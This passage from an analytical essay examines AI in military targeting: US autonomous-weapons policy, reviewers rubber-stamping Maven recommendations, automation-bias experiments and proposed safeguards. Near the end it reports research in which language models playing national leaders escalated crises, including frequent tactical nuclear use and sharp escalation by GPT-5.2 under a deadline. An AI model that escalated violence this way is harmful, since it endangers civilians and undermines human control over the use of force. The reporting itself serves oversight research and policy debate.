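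This reply is strong for missile defence, but two of the dangers remain. Software that misreads a radar track could repeat the mistake on 50 ships in an afternoon, whereas a crew would make it once. A navy could order every ship to switch the software off after one bad shot, but only after someone recognised that the shot was bad. The reply also doesn't help leaders who see only what software shows them. They would have that problem even if people fired every weapon, because AI tools already prepare targets and options for them.

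Johnson sometimes claims more than his reasons support. He writes that AI cannot "effectively, reliably, or safely complement" people in understanding the strategic environment, but accepts that it makes some standard tasks, such as collecting open-source intelligence and managing supplies, faster and more accurate. His argument is stronger against dividing decisions between humans and machines by level of war alone. A rule that lets a machine intercept missiles but not hunt for launchers in a city avoids much of the risk he describes.

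### Legal and moral objections

For each attack, the laws of war require the attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. This comparison is the hardest part to automate, because the advantage depends on the rest of the campaign. Destroying a launcher is worth less if a ceasefire begins in an hour or if the enemy has run out of rockets. A machine that decides whether to hit the launcher would therefore need information from the operational and strategic levels.

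Commanders could make the comparison in advance by programming a limit, such as no attack if anyone is within 200 metres. A person would still make the judgement, but a fixed distance can't take into account that a launcher is about to fire on a hospital. The missiles at sea raise fewer legal problems because nobody is aboard them, although the software must still be able to tell a missile from an airliner.

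Accountability is another objection. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the US directive an "inadequate response" to legal, ethical, security and accountability concerns. A war crimes conviction generally requires intent or recklessness. A commander who used a tested weapon in good faith may have shown neither, and a court can't punish software. The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, as an official explained in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That establishes who must answer for a strike, but punishing someone for an attack they could not have foreseen may still be unfair.

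Some critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because they believe a person should consider another person's life before ending it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Johnson says that programmers can't encode mercy or compassion. Defenders of the weapons can reply that soldiers aren't reliably merciful, and a frightened or angry one may kill people a machine would spare.

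If the moral objection is right, greater accuracy can't overcome it, and the boundary should fall between targets that are objects and targets that are people, regardless of the level of war. Even that boundary is hard to apply to the truck, because it is an object with a crew.

The US used Anthropic's model Claude during the Iran campaign, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This objection would weaken as the technology improved. AP reports that Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

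### What US policy allows

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

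A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what US forces have done so far, but the directive's definition covers weapons that don't need a human in the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

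Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before US forces field them. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or saturation attacks
- supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles
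- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, not people. The destroyer's system would therefore skip the senior review. An autonomous weapon that hunted launchers in a city would go through the review twice, and commanders would then decide when to use it.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyberweapons. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how strict it is.

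On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a revised version by early December. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, gives few clues about the new text. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition if a person supervised it without approving each shot.

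The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemy advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

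The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. It is unclear without the full text whether "actions" means firing or earlier steps, such as nominating a target. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI, and one appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

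### What Congress and the new command would change

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The register might reveal a repeated software error before it spread across a fleet. But the Pentagon testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

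The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed. The draft was still at committee stage, and the full Senate and the House had not yet agreed on a text.

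On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic weapons across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, aims to name a proposed commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, though its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget powers might need new legislation. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar robotics command with narrower buying powers.

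Despite the command's name, its published plans mostly concern buying weapons and getting them to units. Regional commanders would choose the mix of weapons they need and use it in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The plans could put many more autonomous weapons in the field without changing who may authorise them to fire.

### Does any government divide authority by level of war?

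British and NATO policies mainly describe how people should be involved. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. These standards apply to a single shot as much as to a campaign, and leave commanders to decide what is appropriate.

In 2022, China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that governments should ban "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a weapon with a working off switch would escape it. At the same talks in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", The Cove reports. The talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block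 a stricter rule.

None of these policies assigns tactical decisions to machines and reserves operational and strategic ones for people. One practical reason may be that engineers can program a weapon with a list of targets, coordinates and a time limit, and test whether it stays within those limits. They can't program it to act only when the consequences will remain tactical, because that depends on how other people respond.

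The closest thing to a division by level is in nuclear policy. The Senate draft would leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither covers the decision to start a conventional war, presumably because no government has proposed giving that decision to a machine.

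## Does that division hold under pressure?

A government that let machines decide engagements while people controlled campaigns and political choices might struggle to maintain that division in a war. The people approving targets might stop checking them, or software might influence the decisions reserved for people. Fighting might also spread before leaders could meet. Leaders alarmed by a mistake might take back the tactical decisions and lose the speed they had wanted.

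### When approval becomes a formality

The Army's goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, enough to read a label and click. Twenty reviewers would each have 72 seconds per decision, enough to compare a recent satellite picture with the target file, but probably not to phone another headquarters and ask who uses a building now. If a proper check took ten minutes, the unit would need 167 reviewers (1,000 × 10 ÷ 60).

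Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarises reporting by Katrina Manson. Actual campaigns have been slower. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that Maven workflows, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

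| Pace | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour (Army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day (Maven's reported capacity) | 17 seconds | Nearly 6 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Iran) | Nearly 3 minutes | 58 minutes |

These times assume everyone works around the clock. With ten of the 20 on duty at once, each target in the Iranian example could still get almost half an hour. At that pace, a serious check depends more on having enough trained people than on the speed of the software, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team to one person.

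People may also stop checking when they do have time. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. This is one soldier's experience, and it isn't clear from the summary what he was accepting. He may have been confirming that a shape was a vehicle, several steps before anyone decided to fire.

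In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision cycle at which people took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but had to rely on what the earlier steps had passed on. Her information dates from 2023 and 2024.

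CSIS, however, argues that Maven can speed up targeting without lowering the quality of judgement, because people can validate the labels that AI puts on images. That argument doesn't establish how carefully busy staff check them. In Gaza, *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person proposed by an AI system called Lavender. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say early reports of approval within seconds are probably wrong. They think the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders who set the threshold were more responsible for the errors than inattentive operators.

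Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

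Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can have the final say while knowing only what is on the screen. Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the kill chain. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force can't deliberately cut the time for checking targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. That seems right for planned strikes, where the attacker usually sets the pace.

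### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, is easier to measure in an experiment than in a war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify partly hidden aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Each person had five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds.

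In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described that source as either well tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to change when the task was harder, and less likely if they had done well in practice. People with some background in AI had the highest estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so the figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

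The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues looks at wrong advice separately. In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

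Even if reviewers accept only 8 per cent of wrong recommendations, the errors add up when there are many targets. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 5 per cent are wrong, these reviewers will let four wrong ones through every hour.

The real figure could be higher, because participants made only ten judgements, had a guide to the aircraft's features and had no commander waiting for an answer. They also chose an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a targeter may see the machine's label first. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more reliable targeting system might therefore make fewer mistakes, but its users might be less likely to catch them.

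The cadets' results may show that training helps, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were no better at using correct advice, which they failed to follow in about 44 per cent of trials. The researchers can't tell how much of this was distrust and how much was confidence in their own first answer.

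Ignoring a machine can also be deadly, as it was when the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data. Telling people to trust software less would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

### When software frames the higher decisions

AI can influence a campaign without authority to fire, for example by leaving a plan off the shortlist a general sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

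There is little direct evidence that such software distorts higher-level decisions. The aircraft experiments show that advice can change a simple judgement made in seconds, but a general choosing a plan has days, a staff and the right to ask for more options, as President Obama did over Afghanistan. The risk is greater if the staff use the same software to prepare those options, because it may leave out the same things again.

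A large target list could also prolong a campaign. A force that has 500 targets and strikes 100 a day runs out after five days, and someone then has to ask what further bombing would achieve. If software adds 100 targets a day, the force can continue indefinitely without anyone asking. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson applies former Defense Secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry is no substitute for strategy" to the war in Iran.

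But it is hard to show that a long target list has prolonged any particular war. The US agreed to a ceasefire with Iran in April while Maven could still produce new targets within minutes. NATO began its Kosovo campaign with only about 50 approved targets and bombed for 78 days, so a short list doesn't guarantee a short war. Leaders could reduce the risk by setting a date to review the campaign's aims, however many targets remained.

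Some members of Congress want to extend formal controls to the decision support software used in strike planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Their proposal would address some of the gap Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, although better records of what the software recommended wouldn't show a general which options it had left out.

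### When machines fight faster than leaders can meet

Suppose two fleets have automated systems that return fire as soon as a missile hits. If each salvo takes three minutes to arrive, the fleets could exchange ten salvos in the half hour it takes to get a president and his advisers on a call. James Johnson objects to automating the tactical level because of this danger.

A RAND wargame gives some support to this fear. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines are worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down.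 But this was a single game, so it shows how such escalation could happen, not how likely it is.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. In each run, one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in at least some runs, often by building up arms and sometimes with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual safety training.

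The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won. When it knew the game would end at a set point, it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of the time. This fits the concern that a leader who expects to lose if the fighting stops now may take a large risk while there is still time. Faster targeting could create that situation, for example by convincing a government that it will lose its missiles within an hour unless it fires them. But the result doesn't show that haste makes leaders reckless,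 because Payne's deadlines limited the length of the game and not the time the model had to think about each move.

Unlike governments, the language models in these simulations have no soldiers or voters to lose, and they may treat a crisis as a puzzle to win. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that the officials and experts who played old US wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The two groups agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The simulations therefore don't reliably predict what a president would do, but they are a good reason to be careful about letting such models advise a president.

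Real leaders have also stopped after machines fought each other or were lost. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes, then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Losing machines instead of people may make it easier to hold back, but Trump also had hours to think. If an automated battery had fired back at once, Iranians would have died before he decided what to do.

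### When leaders take decisions back

Leaders may respond to these dangers by taking authority away from lower levels, as US commanders did when they took over choosing targets in Baghdad in 1991. Authority over US drone strikes has moved in both directions. In 2013, Obama set rules that sent many proposed strikes outside active war zones to Washington for review. Trump loosened the rules in 2017, Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump loosened them again in 2025.

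A senior officer who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would need 83 hours. If staff referred only one target in 20, the reviews would take just over four hours. Leaders could therefore keep the most sensitive decisions for themselves without slowing most of the others, as NATO tried to do with its 20-casualty threshold over Kosovo. But someone would have to recognise which targets were sensitive, and staff could fail to refer a sensitive target because it was wrongly labelled.

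Shared software makes it easier to move authority up the chain of command. Manson says headquarters can now watch troops' movements and follow a record of the data behind a decision. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) sees a risk that authority will instead scatter among operators acting on AI prompts. She reports that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules, so two allies could see the same data and act differently.

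Both could happen in the same war. A general with a few targets a day has time to intervene in each one, but during a large attack the decisions would probably fall to operators. A government might reasonably accept slower strikes in exchange for more control, so intervention by generals is less worrying than the other failures when targets aren't going to move, though the delay could be fatal for a unit under missile attack.

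### Which safeguards have been tested?

Forced checks have some of the best experimental support, although it comes from civilian tasks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI program's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think before accepting it, for example by having them answer first. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Soldiers might dislike such checks too, and hurried commanders could be tempted to switch them off.

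A forced check also needs an independent source of information, or it may only repeat the original mistake. Kreps proposes attaching the same kinds of details to every AI recommendation, including the time, the model version and the supporting evidence. A reviewer could then see that a record was eight years old. Palantir's feature for re-examining old intelligence is already in use, but no published figures show how many errors it misses.

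Kreps also proposes acting at once on high-confidence identifications, sending medium-confidence ones to a person and collecting more data on the rest. This would save reviewers' time, but it gives little protection against high-confidence mistakes. Image-recognition software may label a building a warehouse with 99 per cent confidence but have no data showing that families now shelter in it. Kreps doesn't report a trial of either proposal.

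Another proposal is to limit the number of targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to require that an operator approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The letter doesn't define "enough". Setting a minimum review time would be one way to define it, and would also cap the pace of approvals. If each review takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can approve at most 120 targets an hour. This limit would suit planned strikes, but applying it to incoming missiles would leave a ship undefended.

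Financial exchanges have tested automatic pauses in real crises, but for military AI they are still mostly an idea. Armed forces sometimes halt training or flying after a serious accident to review procedures, but they can choose a safe time to do that. They could rehearse pauses in targeting during exercises, including who may order one and which defences stay on. Kreps suggests feeding the same data to several units and comparing their responses. Organisers could also plant false targets to see whether reviewers reject them, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

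Washington and Moscow set up a crisis hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a successful call would probably come too late to stop the first automated exchange, though it might prevent the next one.

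Training looks promising after the West Point study, but the software may change faster than people can learn its weaknesses. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. An operator who has learned when one model tends to fail may have to start again with its replacement. Kane and Chaudhry add that the presidential memorandum signed in June called for reliable and controllable systems but didn't direct funding for the work or name an office to ensure it was done.

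The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. Those skills also matter for several of the other safeguards. For example, if officers pause a targeting system because its output looks wrong, someone still has to know how to find and check a target without it.
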